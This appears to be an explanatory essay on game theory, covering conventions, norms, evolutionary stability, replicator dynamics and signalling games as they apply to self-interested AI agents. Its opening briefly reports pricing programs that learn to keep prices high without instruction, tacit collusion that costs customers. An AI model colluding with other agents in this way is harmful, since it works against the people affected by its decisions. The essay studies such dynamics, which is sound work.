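# Arbitrary conventions and substantive norms among self-interested AI agents

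## The basic ideas of games, conventions and norms

AI agents that each pursue their own payoff and interact repeatedly can settle on shared patterns of behaviour that nobody designed. For example, when language models (programs that produce text) meet in random pairs and score a point whenever both pick the same letter as a name, the whole group can end up using one letter, even though nobody told them which to use. Similarly, pricing programs that sell against each other and learn from their own profits can end up keeping prices high without being told to compete less. In both cases, each agent keeps adjusting to what the others do until no agent can gain much by changing alone.

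Both outcomes could have been different. Another letter would have worked just as well, but the customers, who had no say in the prices, would have preferred lower ones. Whether a pattern could have been different is therefore a separate question from whether it leaves anyone worse off. A pattern is a *substantive norm* when some other available equilibrium would leave someone, inside or outside the group, clearly better or worse off. The tools for studying both questions come from game theory and from philosophers who used it to explain language, money and property.

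### Games, payoffs and equilibria

In game theory, a game is a model of a situation in which what each party gets depends on what the others do. *Measuring Conventionality* (O'Connor, 2020) lists its parts: the players, the strategies open to them, the payoff each player receives for every combination of strategies, and what the players know. A payoff is the number a player tries to increase.

In the driving game, two drivers approach each other and each picks a side of the road. In the table, one driver chooses the row and the other chooses the column. Each cell lists the row driver's payoff first.

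| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both drive on the same side, a driver who switches alone reduces their payoff from 1 to 0. A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of choices from which no agent gains by departing alone. The driving game has two in which each driver picks a side rather than choosing at random. A *coordination game* is a game with several equilibria, in which agents do well by matching or complementing one another's choices.

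Equilibria need not be equally good. In the Stag Hunt, a story that goes back to Rousseau, hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay with the hunt, while anyone can catch a hare alone. Brian Skyrms, in *Evolution, Norms, and the Social Contract*, gives it these payoffs:

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Two stag hunters have no reason to change, since a hunter who switches to hare loses a point. Two hare hunters have no reason to change either, because a lone stag hunter gets nothing. Both combinations are equilibria, and both hunters prefer the one where they hunt stag.

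The Prisoner's Dilemma offers no such second chance. Skyrms's version has these numbers:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each player earns one point more by defecting, whatever the other does. Defecting earns 4 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 2 instead of 1 if the other defects. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, although both players would do better if both cooperated. In an equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only their own choice. The result may still be bad for the players, and the tables don't show how it affects anyone else.

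An AI agent is self-interested in this setting if its own payoff guides its behaviour, whether or not it wants or feels anything. A reinforcement-learning agent, which learns by trial and error, gets its payoff from training. It comes to repeat actions that bring it reward, and other agents' rewards have no influence unless a designer includes them. A language model more often gets its payoff from an instruction to maximise its own points. An instruction ties behaviour to payoff less closely than a training reward does, because the model may follow it imperfectly or fall back on habits from earlier training, such as splitting things evenly. Francesco Guala, in *The Normativity of Lewis Conventions*, distinguishes self-interest, the pursuit of whatever the agent's utility includes, from selfishness, the pursuit of its own material gain. A pricing agent whose reward counted its customers' savings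 would be self-interested in Guala's sense but not selfish.

### Lewis's conditions for a convention

In *Convention* (1969), David Lewis asked how language could rest on convention when people had no language in which to agree on one. He answered that people can solve a recurring coordination problem by expecting one another to go on as before. In his home town of Oberlin, Ohio, the telephone system for years cut off local calls after three minutes. If both parties rang back, or neither did, they stayed disconnected. Residents came to follow the rule that the original caller rings back and the other waits. The rule could instead have been that the older person calls, or the one whose name comes first in the alphabet. According to *Convention for One* (2026), Lewis's account and the work that followed it are arguably still the received view in philosophy.

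The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out his full definition. It concerns a regularity R in how the members of a population behave in some recurring situation. R is a convention if these conditions hold in every instance of the situation:

1. All members follow R.
2. All of them expect the rest to follow it.
3. Their preferences over the possible combinations of actions are approximately the same.
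4. Given that all, or all but one, follow R, each member prefers that everybody follow it.
5. There is an alternative R′, incompatible with R, that each member would prefer everybody to follow if all, or all but one, were following R′ instead.

Lewis adds that all this must be common knowledge: everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on upwards.

The fifth condition makes conventions arbitrary. It requires an alternative to R, but the alternative does not have to be as good as R or as likely. Guala describes a laboratory game in which groups of three earned money if all of them pressed the same coloured button. Red and Blue paid the same, but 93 of the 141 participants pressed Red in the first round, probably because it was the button on the left, and Red was twice as likely as Blue to become the group's convention.

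The third condition, near-coincidence of interests, rules out serious conflict. Lewis requires only that the differences between agents' payoffs within any one cell of the table be small compared with some of the differences between cells, so the payoffs need not be identical. In his example, people who want to meet prefer different places, but they would much rather meet in a place they like less than miss each other. The largest difference within a cell is 0.5, and the largest between cells is 1.5.

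The fourth condition reflects what Lewis calls a coordination equilibrium, in which nobody would gain if any single agent, themselves or another, departed from the pattern. A Nash equilibrium requires only that nobody would gain by changing their own action. On the road, I would not gain from your switching lanes, since that would endanger me too. Mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma is a Nash equilibrium but not a coordination equilibrium, because I get 2 when we both defect and would have got 4 if you alone had cooperated. Lewis also gives the example of a party where everyone dresses alike, but some guests would enjoy having an oddly dressed person to sneer at. Their uniformity is an equilibrium but not a convention in his sense.

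It is harder to say whether hare hunting is a convention. Lewis counts it as a poor one, because nobody would join a stag hunt that was bound to fail. The philosopher Seumas Miller objected that it does not meet the definition, since someone catching hares does not care whether the others catch hares too. Skyrms's payoffs support Miller's objection, because a hare hunter gets 3 whatever the others do. Hare hunting meets the coordination test's requirement that no one would gain from another's departure, but not the fourth condition's requirement that people positively prefer conformity.

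Lewis also had an example close to the pricing agents. He imagined a few contented sellers who dare not agree openly on prices, since that would be an illegal conspiracy, and who instead follow a price leader. A seller who goes higher loses customers, and one who goes lower provokes retaliation. Lewis called this a convention, but it fits his own test awkwardly, because rivals would gain if a seller charged too much and lost customers to them. More importantly, the five conditions concern only the preferences of the population's members, who here are the sellers, so a high cost to customers would not make the arrangement fail any of them.

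Lewis's definition has the opposite problem with patterns that involve conflict within the group, because it excludes them. The economist Robert Sugden considered people who repeatedly contest some item and follow the rule "fight if you already hold it, give way if you don't". Nobody gains by breaking the rule alone, and the reverse rule could have taken hold instead. But each person would prefer that the others always gave way, so the rule fails the fourth condition. It would be odd for a study of who gets less to exclude such cases by definition. Evolutionary work usually defines conventions more broadly. O'Connor treats a convention as a self-reinforcing pattern that might have been otherwise, and does not require common knowledge. Leaving that requirement out also suits learning programs, which may have no beliefs about what other programs know.

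### Two accounts of norms

Skyrms defines norms as "conventions that are backed by sanctions", where a sanction is a legal or social penalty for breaking a rule. The sanction may matter little. Lewis noted that the highway patrol punishes Americans who drive on the left, but that he would drive on the left anyway if everyone else did. The punishment is unnecessary when it agrees with the convention, and the convention would outweigh it if the two conflicted.

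For Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society* (2006), social norms do a different job. Conventions solve games that were coordination games from the start. Social norms deal with mixed-motive games, where interests conflict but there is a joint gain to be had, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They transform such a game into a coordination game. Guala shows the change with a pair of tables, combined here:

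| Choices | Payoffs before | Payoffs after |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| One cooperates, the other defects | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

In the original game, a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3. Guilt, a reproach or the loss of future business lowers that payoff to 0, so cooperating becomes the best reply to a cooperator. Defecting is still the best reply to a defector. The new game therefore has two equilibria, like the Stag Hunt, and people reach the better one only if they expect enough others to follow the norm. Bicchieri argues that people go back to playing the original game when they don't expect this.

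The effect of a sanction depends on which defectors it applies to. If players in Skyrms's Prisoner's Dilemma lose 1.5 points for defecting against a cooperator, exploiting a cooperator earns 2.5 instead of 4. That is less than the 3 from cooperating, so mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. Mutual defection still earns each player 2 and remains an equilibrium too. If every defector loses 1.5 points, mutual defection earns each player only 0.5, less than the 1 that a lone cooperator gets. Cooperating is then best whatever the other player does, and mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium. Whether a pattern of behavior could have been otherwise can therefore depend on how others enforce it, as well as on the underlying game.

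Skyrms includes sanctions in his definition of a norm, whereas Bicchieri holds that a social norm may go entirely unenforced, because people can follow it out of expectation or habit. In both accounts, a norm depends partly on how others regard or treat those who keep or break it. Neither account makes norms good by definition. Bicchieri says that many norms are not socially beneficial, and that they are hard to get rid of once established.

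### Evolutionary stability

Evolutionary game theory studies how a group arrives at one equilibrium and why it stays there, which the ideas above don't explain. It replaces the two deliberating players with a large population whose members meet in pairs, each with a strategy.

Staying put is the simpler matter. Write u(s,t) for the payoff to an agent playing s against an agent playing t. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) gives the definition that the biologist John Maynard Smith proposed. A strategy s is *evolutionarily stable* if, for every other strategy t,

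- u(s,s) > u(t,s), or
- u(s,s) = u(t,s) and u(s,t) > u(t,t).

When a few newcomers play t and everyone else plays s, nearly all meetings are with s-players, so each strategy's success depends mainly on how well it does against s. If t does worse than s against s-players, the newcomers dwindle. If the two do equally well, the outcome depends on the rare meetings with newcomers, and s survives only if it does better in those than t does.

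Driving on the left is evolutionarily stable because, against others who drive on the left, it earns 1 while driving on the right earns 0. Driving on the right is stable for the same reason. Tossing a coin before every encounter is a Nash equilibrium, because every choice earns ½ on average against a coin-tosser, but it is not evolutionarily stable. A newcomer who always drives on the left also averages ½ against coin-tossers, but earns 1 against other left-drivers, against whom a coin-tosser would average only ½, so the coin-tossers' share of the population shrinks. So although every evolutionarily stable strategy is a Nash equilibrium, not every Nash equilibrium is evolutionarily stable.

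Evolutionary stability shows only that a strategy can persist once it is common, not that it is good in any other way. Defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma is evolutionarily stable because defecting against a defector earns 2, while cooperating earns 1. Hunting hare in the Stag Hunt is also stable, because hunting hare among hare hunters earns 3 and hunting stag earns 0, even though everyone would eat better if they all hunted stag.

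### Replicator dynamics and basins of attraction

How a population gets to an equilibrium depends on how its members change. The standard model is the *replicator dynamics*, in which strategies that earn more than the average become more common. In the simple form given by *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory* (2025), the equation is

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

where xᵢ is the share of the population playing strategy i, fᵢ is what that strategy currently earns, and f̄ is the population's average payoff.

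In the driving game, let x be the share who drive on the left. A left-driver meets another left-driver with probability x and so earns x on average. A right-driver earns 1 − x. The average over everyone is x² + (1 − x)². Putting these into the equation gives

dx/dt = x[x − x² − (1 − x)²] = 3x² − x − 2x³ = x(1 − x)(2x − 1).

The last form equals zero at x = 0, x = ½ and x = 1, so change stops at those points. Between 0 and 1 the first two factors are positive, so the sign depends on 2x − 1. The share of left-drivers therefore grows until everyone drives on the left if it starts above one half, and shrinks to zero if it starts below. An equilibrium's *basin of attraction* is the set of starting points from which a population ends at that equilibrium. Here the basins of x = 0 and x = 1 each cover half the range. The equilibrium at x = ½ is unstable, because any small deviation from it grows.

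Suppose that in every round each strategy's share grows or shrinks in proportion to its payoff relative to the average. If 60 per cent of a population starts out driving on the left, that share rises to 69 per cent, 84 per cent and 96 per cent over the next three rounds. A population that starts at 40 per cent moves towards driving on the right at the same speed. A small accident in the early rounds can decide which side everyone ends up driving on, and the only advantage of that side is that other drivers already use it.

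Changing the payoffs changes which starting points lead to each option. O'Connor considers a version in which coordinating on one option has a payoff of 50 and coordinating on the other has a payoff of 1. The population then ends up at the better option from about 98 per cent of starting points. She suggests that if nothing is known about where a population starts, the size of an option's basin (the share of starting points that lead to it) can serve as the probability of ending there.

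A better equilibrium does not always have a bigger basin of attraction, however. In the Stag Hunt, a stag hunter earns 4x when a share x of the population hunts stag, and a hare hunter always earns 3. Stag hunting therefore spreads only if x is above ¾, so its basin covers a quarter of the range. Hare hunting, the worse equilibrium, attracts the other three quarters because it is safe. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperators always earn one point less than defectors, so any mixed population moves towards defection.

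These sums assume that agents meet at random, but who meets whom can matter as much as the payoffs. Skyrms points out that if cooperators met only cooperators, and defectors only defectors, cooperators would do better even in the Prisoner's Dilemma, earning 3 points each while defectors earned 2.

### Learning and imitation as evolution

The programs in these examples have no offspring, but the equation still applies because it requires only that more successful strategies become more common. *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* contrasts biological models, in which fitter individuals reproduce more, with cultural ones, in which others imitate them more often. The two processes can produce different results because an imitator has to notice what others are doing and work out who is doing well. A strategy that is hard to learn, or whose rewards are hard to see, may therefore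 fail to spread even though it is successful.

A single agent learning by trial and error can follow the same equation with nobody to copy. *A game theoretic framework for incentive-based models of intrinsic motivation* cites a result by Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin, who linked a simple learning rule, due to John Cross, to the replicator dynamics. Suppose an agent drives on the left with probability p. Each time it acts, it receives a payoff between 0 and 1, and it moves the probability of the action it has just taken that fraction of the way towards 1. With probability p it drives on the left, earns f_L on average, and raises p by f_L(1 − p). With probability 1 − p it drives on the right, earns f_R, and lowers p by f_R·p. The expected change is

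p·f_L(1 − p) − (1 − p)·f_R·p = p(1 − p)(f_L − f_R),

which is the replicator equation for two strategies, with a probability inside one agent in place of a share of a population. If each step is small, luck largely averages out and the agent stays close to the equation's path for a while. Two such learners facing each other in the driving game tend towards the left when their starting probabilities of driving left add up to more than 1, and towards the right when they add up to less.

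Modern AI agents do not follow Cross's rule exactly. Many learning algorithms explore at random or condition their choices on earlier rounds, which allows strategies that the small tables leave out. A language model in an experiment usually keeps the same parameters between rounds, and only the record of past rounds that it reads before choosing changes. For agents like these, the replicator equation is a baseline for working out which equilibria are available and roughly how hard each is to reach, but experiments are needed to find out how the agents actually behave.

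## How signals acquire meaning by chance

Unlike the side of the road a population settles on in the driving game, a signal has to come to stand for something. In Lewis's example in *Convention*, the sexton of Boston's Old North Church was to hang one lantern if the British came by land and two if they came by sea, so that Paul Revere would know which warning to carry. The opposite code would have worked just as well. Revere and the sexton could agree on theirs because they already had a language. Lewis's signalling game models the harder case, in which two agents start with no language and any code has to develop from their behaviour.

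### Two states, two signals, two acts

The simplest version has one sender and one receiver. The world is in state 1 or state 2, with equal probability. The sender sees the state and sends a signal, red or green. The receiver sees only the signal and does act 1 or act 2. Both get a payoff of 1 if the act's number matches the state's, and 0 otherwise.

A sender's strategy fixes a signal for each state, and a receiver's strategy fixes an act for each signal, so each player has four strategies. *Evolutionary dynamics of Lewis signaling games* (Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues, 2009) gives the average payoff for each pair of strategies. The sender and receiver earn the same amount, so each cell of the payoff table needs only one number.

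| Sender | Red → act 1, green → act 2 | Red → act 2, green → act 1 | Always act 1 | Always act 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **State 1 → red, state 2 → green** | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| **State 1 → green, state 2 → red** | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| **Always red** | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| **Always green** | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

The two cells with a payoff of 1 are the *signalling systems*, the equilibria in which each state has its own signal and the receiver always acts correctly. Swapping red and green in both players' strategies turns one system into the other without changing the payoffs, which is why Lewis could use the game to model purely conventional meaning.

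The four cells at the bottom right are also equilibria. In them, the sender *pools* the states, sending the same signal in both, and the receiver does the same act whatever the signal. Neither can gain by changing alone, because the receiver ignores the signal and the signal carries no information about the state.

Evolutionary stability distinguishes the two kinds of equilibrium. Suppose each agent is the sender half the time and the receiver half the time, so its strategy covers both roles. In a population that uses the first signalling system, everyone earns 1. A newcomer who sends differently earns at most ½ as a sender, and one who responds differently earns at most ½ as a receiver. Any newcomer with a different strategy therefore earns less than 1 on average against the existing population, so the system is evolutionarily stable.

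In a population where everyone always sends red and always does act 1, everyone earns ½. A few newcomers who use the first signalling system also earn ½ against these residents, in either role. But they earn 1 when they meet one another, while a resident who meets a newcomer still earns ½. Pooling therefore fails the second part of Maynard Smith's test, and the newcomers spread.

### From a small difference to a shared meaning

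The stability test leaves open which of the two codes a population will reach. To follow that, it helps to set pooling aside for a moment and to keep senders and receivers in separate populations. Let x be the share of senders who use red for state 1 and green for state 2, while the rest do the opposite. Let y be the share of receivers who read the signals in the first way, while the rest read them in the opposite way. Senders of the first kind earn y on average and the others earn 1 − y. The replicator dynamics then give

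dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2y − 1) and dy/dt = y(1 − y)(2x − 1).

Each population moves towards the code that most of the other population uses. If x and y are both exactly one half, nothing changes. Suppose that, by chance, 52 per cent of senders use red for state 1, while the receivers are still evenly divided. If shares grow each round in proportion to payoff, the senders' shares stay the same in the first round, because both codes earn them ½. The share of receivers who read red as state 1 grows, because they are right 52 per cent of the time and the others only 48 per cent. After one round both shares are at 52 per cent, and over the next six rounds they rise to 54, 58, 65, 78, 93 and 99 per cent. If 52 per cent of senders had started out using red for state 2, red would have come to mean state 2 just as quickly.

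This calculation leaves out senders who ignore the state and receivers who ignore the signal. Huttegger and colleagues included them and found that they make no difference to the outcome. The average payoff in the population rises along every path, so the population cannot cycle and must approach an equilibrium. Every equilibrium other than the two signalling systems is unstable, so almost every starting point leads to one of those two systems.

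Single agents that learn from reward can do the same. Huttegger and colleagues cite a proof by Argiento and others that two simple reinforcement learners playing this game arrive at a signalling system with probability one. The proof covers only simple learners in this two-state game, but more complicated learners have also developed shared codes in simulations. *Models of symbol emergence in communication* (Zubek, Korbak and Raczaszek-Leonardi, 2023) reviews many simulations in which artificial agents learned a shared mapping from signals to objects without any central authority. In one of these, by Lazaridou and others, agents trained by reinforcement succeeded using the raw pixels of images instead of ready-made states, though they tended to develop an ad hoc vocabulary that suited the particular game.

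### Unequal states

In 1996 Skyrms wrote that the emergence of meaning was "a moral certainty". He withdrew the claim ("I was wrong") after working through less convenient cases. "Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games", a chapter of his book *Signals*, sets out these cases, beginning with states that are not equally likely.

Suppose that state 1 occurs 90 per cent of the time, and that half the senders always send red and half always send green. Receivers who always do act 1 are right 90 per cent of the time. If a few newcomers do act 1 on red and act 2 on green, they are right only 50 per cent of the time, because the residents' signals are unrelated to the state. When the states were equally likely, no one was right more than 50 per cent of the time, so listening to the signals was no disadvantage while it spread. Here, listeners are right 40 percentage points less often than receivers who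 always do act 1.

The trap depends on the residents using both signals. If they all sent red, a newcomer could respond to green without losing anything, since only other newcomers would send it. So all red and all green are unstable, but a population can evolve to any mixture in between. This becomes more likely as the states become more unequal in probability, but it also matters less, since a pooling population that is right 99 per cent of the time has little to gain from a code.

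Some random experimentation can free the population. In the *replicator-mutator dynamics*, a fraction e of each generation takes up a strategy at random instead of inheriting one:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ[(1 − e)fᵢ − f̄] + (e/n)f̄,

where n is the number of strategies. For a learning program the counterpart of e is the rate at which it tries out random actions. While receivers ignore the signals, no sender strategy does better than another, so mutation alone decides the senders' mixture and evens it out. The whole range of pooling equilibria shrinks to one point. According to Skyrms, Josef Hofbauer and Simon Huttegger calculated when that point is stable. With small and equal mutation rates for senders and receivers, it is unstable, and signalling evolves, as long as the likelier state has a probability below a value between 0.78 and 0.79. Above that value, signalling evolves from some starting points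 and not from others. If receivers experiment twice as often as senders, pooling is unstable however unequal the states are.

Signalling also emerges more easily when the rare state has higher stakes. If the right act earns 1 in a state that occurs 90 per cent of the time and 9 in a state that occurs 10 per cent of the time, each state contributes 0.9 to the average payoff, and the game is as favourable to signalling as the original one. Skyrms's example of such a rare state is the presence of a predator. It also helps if agents meet others with the same strategy more often than they would by chance. Skyrms found that when the two states have probabilities of 20 and 80 per cent, the most resistant pooling population becomes unstable once about 45 per cent of encounters are guaranteed to be between agents with the same strategy and the rest are random.

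### Three states and partial pooling

With three equally likely states, three signals and three acts, players can also get stuck in *partial pooling*. For example, suppose senders use red in both state 1 and state 2, while in state 3 some send green and others blue. Receivers do act 3 on either green or blue, so those two signals are synonyms. On red, some receivers do act 1 and others act 2. The players succeed two thirds of the time, compared with one third under complete pooling and always under a signalling system.

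Giving one of the two synonyms to state 2 would solve the problem, but when both mixtures are even, newcomers who adopt this convention die out if they are few. A newcomer who sends blue in state 2 gets act 3 from the residents, which is wrong, whereas red would have got the right act half the time. A newcomer who answers blue with act 2 is wrong whenever a resident uses blue for state 3. Either newcomer succeeds only half the time with residents, who succeed two thirds of the time with one another. Newcomers whose rules match always succeed with one another, but on these payoffs they do better than the residents only if they make up more than a quarter of both populations.

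If every sender uses green for state 3, however, blue is free, and newcomers may be able to give it a new meaning without losing anything. Partial pooling is therefore unstable at the corners, where everyone in each population does the same thing, and stable when both populations are mixed. Huttegger (2007), in *Evolution and the Explanation of Meaning*, showed that such states of partial communication can evolve with positive probability. Pawlowitsch (2008) proved the same by another method. Both proofs cover every game of this type with more than two equally likely states.

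In simulations of the replicator dynamics with three states, about 4.7 per cent of random starting points led to partial pooling and the rest to signalling systems. With mutation added at a rate of 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent, every run ended close to a signalling system.

Those simulations treat the population as infinitely large. Huttegger and colleagues also ran finite populations, in which at each step one random sender and one random receiver take up a strategy from their own population, with common and successful strategies more likely to spread. These are the percentages of runs that ended at or near a signalling system:

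| Senders and receivers (each) | No mutation | 1% mutation | 5% mutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 93.4 | 94.2 | 98.0 |
| 1,000 | 85.6 | 91.9 | 97.8 |
| 100 | 41.4 | 62.9 | 79.5 |

Small groups do much worse, because luck can eliminate a useful strategy before it spreads. Without mutation, some groups of 100 ended with outcomes worse than partial pooling. (With only two states, by contrast, populations of 1,000 reached a signalling system more than 98 per cent of the time.) Mutation helps many groups escape poor outcomes but makes the resulting code less reliable. The average payoff in runs that reached a signalling system was about 0.98 with 1 per cent mutation and about 0.90 with 5 per cent.

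Given enough time, a finite group should escape the trap. In *Dynamics in atomic signaling games*, Fox, Touri and Shamma (2013) studied agents that usually copy the most successful member of the group and occasionally change their own code at random. They proved that, as the random changes become rarer, the group spends almost all of its time sharing a single code that is as efficient as the number of signals allows. No efficient code has an advantage over another, so the group drifts from one to the next over the generations, as human languages do. However, this result concerns the very long run. Huttegger and colleagues stopped their runs with mutation after 100 steps per member of the population. At a mutation rate of 1 per cent, about 6 per cent of the largest populations still had no full code by then.

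### When sender and receiver want different things

In all of these games the sender and the receiver want the same act. Economists call a message *cheap talk* if sending it doesn't reduce the sender's payoff or commit anyone to anything. How much such a message can convey depends on how closely the sender's and receiver's interests align. For example, a seller may know whether a product is good and want a sale either way, while the buyer wants only good products. If some message persuaded the buyer, every seller would send it. The only possible outcome is therefore pooling, in which the message doesn't help the buyer distinguish good products from bad.

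Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out the intermediate cases in 1982. In the standard version of their model, the state is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The receiver wants to choose an act equal to the state, and the sender wants an act that is higher by an amount b. Precise reports cannot last, because the sender would always exaggerate. Rough reports can. Suppose the sender reports only "low" or "high", with the boundary at a. The receiver responds with the middle of the reported range, which is a/2 or (1 + a)/2. A sender whose state lies exactly on the boundary must be indifferent between the two responses, so the act that sender would like best, a + b, has to lie halfway between them:

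a + b = a/2 + ¼, and so a = ½ − 2b.

If b is 0.1, "low" covers everything up to 0.3 and "high" covers the rest. If b is ¼ or more, the "low" range disappears and the sender's messages carry no information. The tutorial *Cheap talk and strategic communication* computes these equilibria for a range of values of b. As b grows, the number of usable messages falls, the ranges become more unequal, and less information gets through.

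A cost can restore honesty if it exceeds what a liar would gain. Suppose that help is worth 1 to an agent in serious need and 0.3 to one that could manage without it. If asking costs 0.4, only the needy agent gains by asking, so a helper can trust the request. To be believed, the needy agent gives up 0.4 of the benefit and keeps 0.6. Biologists call this the handicap principle. However, a population may have great difficulty reaching such an equilibrium. *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* simulated 1,000 random versions of a game about requests for help, each from 1,000 random starting populations. Honest costly signalling was an equilibrium in every version, but in almost half of them its basin of attraction was extremely small.

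A sender whose interests differ from the receiver's can exploit a code that already works. Skyrms defines deception without reference to intentions, so the definition can be applied to bacteria and computer programs. A signal misinforms if it makes a false state seem more probable to the receiver, and a misinforming signal deceives if sending it regularly benefits the sender and leaves the receiver worse off. Martínez objects in *Deception as cooperation* that this definition is too broad. When sender and receiver have partly different interests and must use a limited channel, some fully cooperative arrangements count as deceptive even though neither side exploits the other.

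Deception can take the form of partial pooling, in which different kinds of sender use one signal. *How Signaling Games Explain Mimicry at Many Levels* illustrates this with wine bottles. Two Chianti producers who share a distinctive bottle both benefit, and their customers lose nothing. A producer of some other wine who copied the bottle would benefit at the customers' expense. Such copying is partly self-limiting. If a buyer gains 1 from a real Chianti and loses 2 on an imitation, the buyer gains on average from trusting the bottle only while more than two thirds of such bottles are genuine. If the share falls below that, buyers stop trusting the bottle, and honest producers lose their signal as well.

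### Putting a signal in front of another game

The signals so far have been about the state of the world, but Skyrms also studied agents who exchange signals about nothing before they play a different game. In the Stag Hunt, agents who hunt stag together get 4 each, an agent who hunts stag alone gets 0, and hare hunters get 3. Stag hunting spreads only if more than three quarters of the population hunts stag at the start. Skyrms (2001) explains in *The Stag Hunt* that random experiments will eventually move a population out of either equilibrium, but that when these shocks are small, it spends almost all of its time hunting hare.

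Each agent now sends a red or green signal before choosing whether to hunt stag or hare. The signals have no prior meaning and do not affect the payoffs. A strategy specifies which signal to send, what to hunt if the partner sends red, and what to hunt if the partner sends green, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 strategies. An agent can always hunt stag, always hunt hare, hunt stag only if its partner sends red, or hunt stag only if its partner sends green. It can combine any of these four policies with either signal.

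Imagine a population whose members all send red and always hunt hare. A few newcomers send green, hunt stag with anyone else who sends green, and hunt hare with anyone who sends red. Against the residents they earn 3, exactly what the residents earn. With one another they earn 4. If z is the newcomers' share of the population, they average 3 + z, the residents earn 3, and the replicator equation becomes

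dz/dt = z²(1 − z).

This is positive for every share between 0 and 1. The newcomers' advantage is tiny while they are rare, but they can spread without first reaching a threshold share. Hare hunting, which was evolutionarily stable without signals, no longer is. The economist Arthur Robson described this mechanism, known as the *secret handshake*, in 1990. Signallers use an otherwise unused signal to recognise and cooperate with one another, and treat everyone else as everyone else treats them.

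The handshake can fail. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) lists two obstacles that Karl Wärneryd and Karl Schlag, among others, pointed out. The residents may already use every available signal, which leaves none for the newcomers. Or the residents may respond to an unfamiliar signal in a way that makes the newcomers earn less than the residents do.

The first obstacle is smaller when fewer hare hunters send green. Suppose a share g of them do. A newcomer who meets one of these hunts stag alone and gets nothing, so newcomers do better than hare hunters only if their own share of the group exceeds 3g/(1 + 3g). This threshold is 75 per cent if all the hare hunters send green, the same as in the game without signals. It falls to 60 per cent if half of them do and 23 per cent if a tenth do, and it disappears if none do. A signal therefore helps newcomers most when it is rare among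 hare hunters. Both signals earn the hare hunters the same, so nothing keeps their mixture of signals fixed, and in a finite group a signal can become rare by chance.

Skyrms (2013) reports in *Natural Social Contracts* that, starting from random mixtures of all eight strategies, adding two signals reverses the sizes of the two basins of attraction, so that most starting points lead to stag hunting. The signals may mean nothing at the end, because once everybody hunts stag with everybody, it makes no difference who sends which signal. In *Signals, Evolution and the Explanatory Power of Transient Information*, Skyrms (2002) therefore attributes the change to information that the signals carry only temporarily, before the population settles.

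He also found new mixed equilibria in which signals remain informative. In one possible mixture, half the population sends red, half sends green, and everyone hunts stag only with partners who sent the other colour. Each agent earns 4 half the time and 3 the other half, for an average of 3.5. Everyone would get 4 if they all hunted stag, but nobody can do better by changing alone, so signals can keep a population in a worse equilibrium as well as help it leave one.

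Robert Aumann questioned whether talk could work here at all. Suppose that a hare hunter does slightly better when the partner hunts stag, because that leaves more hares. Each player then wants the other to hunt stag, whatever they intend to do themselves. *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility* (Charness, 1998) quotes Aumann's conclusion that an agreement to hunt stag "conveys no information about what the players will do". The objection is strong for players who reason about one another's motives before a single game. In an evolving population, a signal's meaning depends on what its senders have mostly done. If hunting hare earned 3.5 against a stag hunter, an agent that gave the handshake and then hunted hare would still earn less among handshakers than the 4 it could have earned by hunting stag. But where such agents are common, an agent that gives the handshake and hunts stag is likely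 to do badly.

Experiments tend to support the optimistic view. According to Skyrms, Cooper and others found in 1992 that players in a two-person Stag Hunt almost always cooperated when both could send messages. Their participants already shared a language, so the experiment is weak evidence about meaningless signals. Miller and Moser's adaptive computer agents started with meaningless messages and also did better in the Stag Hunt than agents without messages.

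The effect extends to fairness. In the bargaining game that Skyrms used, two agents each demand one third, one half or two thirds of a resource. Each gets what it demands if the demands add up to no more than the whole, and otherwise both get nothing. Without signals, 62 per cent of starting points lead to a population in which everyone demands half. The rest lead to an equal mix of agents who demand one third and agents who demand two thirds. Both kinds average only one third, because agents who demand two thirds get nothing when they meet each other.

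With three signals, an agent must choose which one to send and which of three demands to make in response to each, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 strategies. More than 98 per cent of starting points now lead to the equal split. Signals can break up the unequal mixture through the handshake. Newcomers with an unused signal can demand half from one another and one third from everyone else. They earn one third from the residents, which is what the residents earn, and one half from one another.

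The choice of signal is arbitrary in all these games, because swapping red and green in everyone's strategy leaves all the payoffs the same. But the presence of signals changes how likely a population is to hunt stag or divide equally. A designer who gives agents a spare message field may therefore influence how they share resources, even though messages in that field mean nothing at first and may look meaningless again by the time anyone examines them.

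### Small groups and false handshakes

Francisco Santos, Jorge Pacheco and Skyrms tested these conclusions in small groups in 2011. From time to time a newcomer replaces a member and usually copies someone in the group, with successful strategies more likely to be copied. Very occasionally the newcomer brings in a new strategy. Such a group never settles permanently, so they measured the share of time it spent in each condition. Without signals, it spent most of its time hunting hare. Skyrms reports that signals increased the time spent hunting stag, that more signals increased it further, and that four or five were enough for a remarkable change. One reason may be that having more signals makes it more likely that one is unused.

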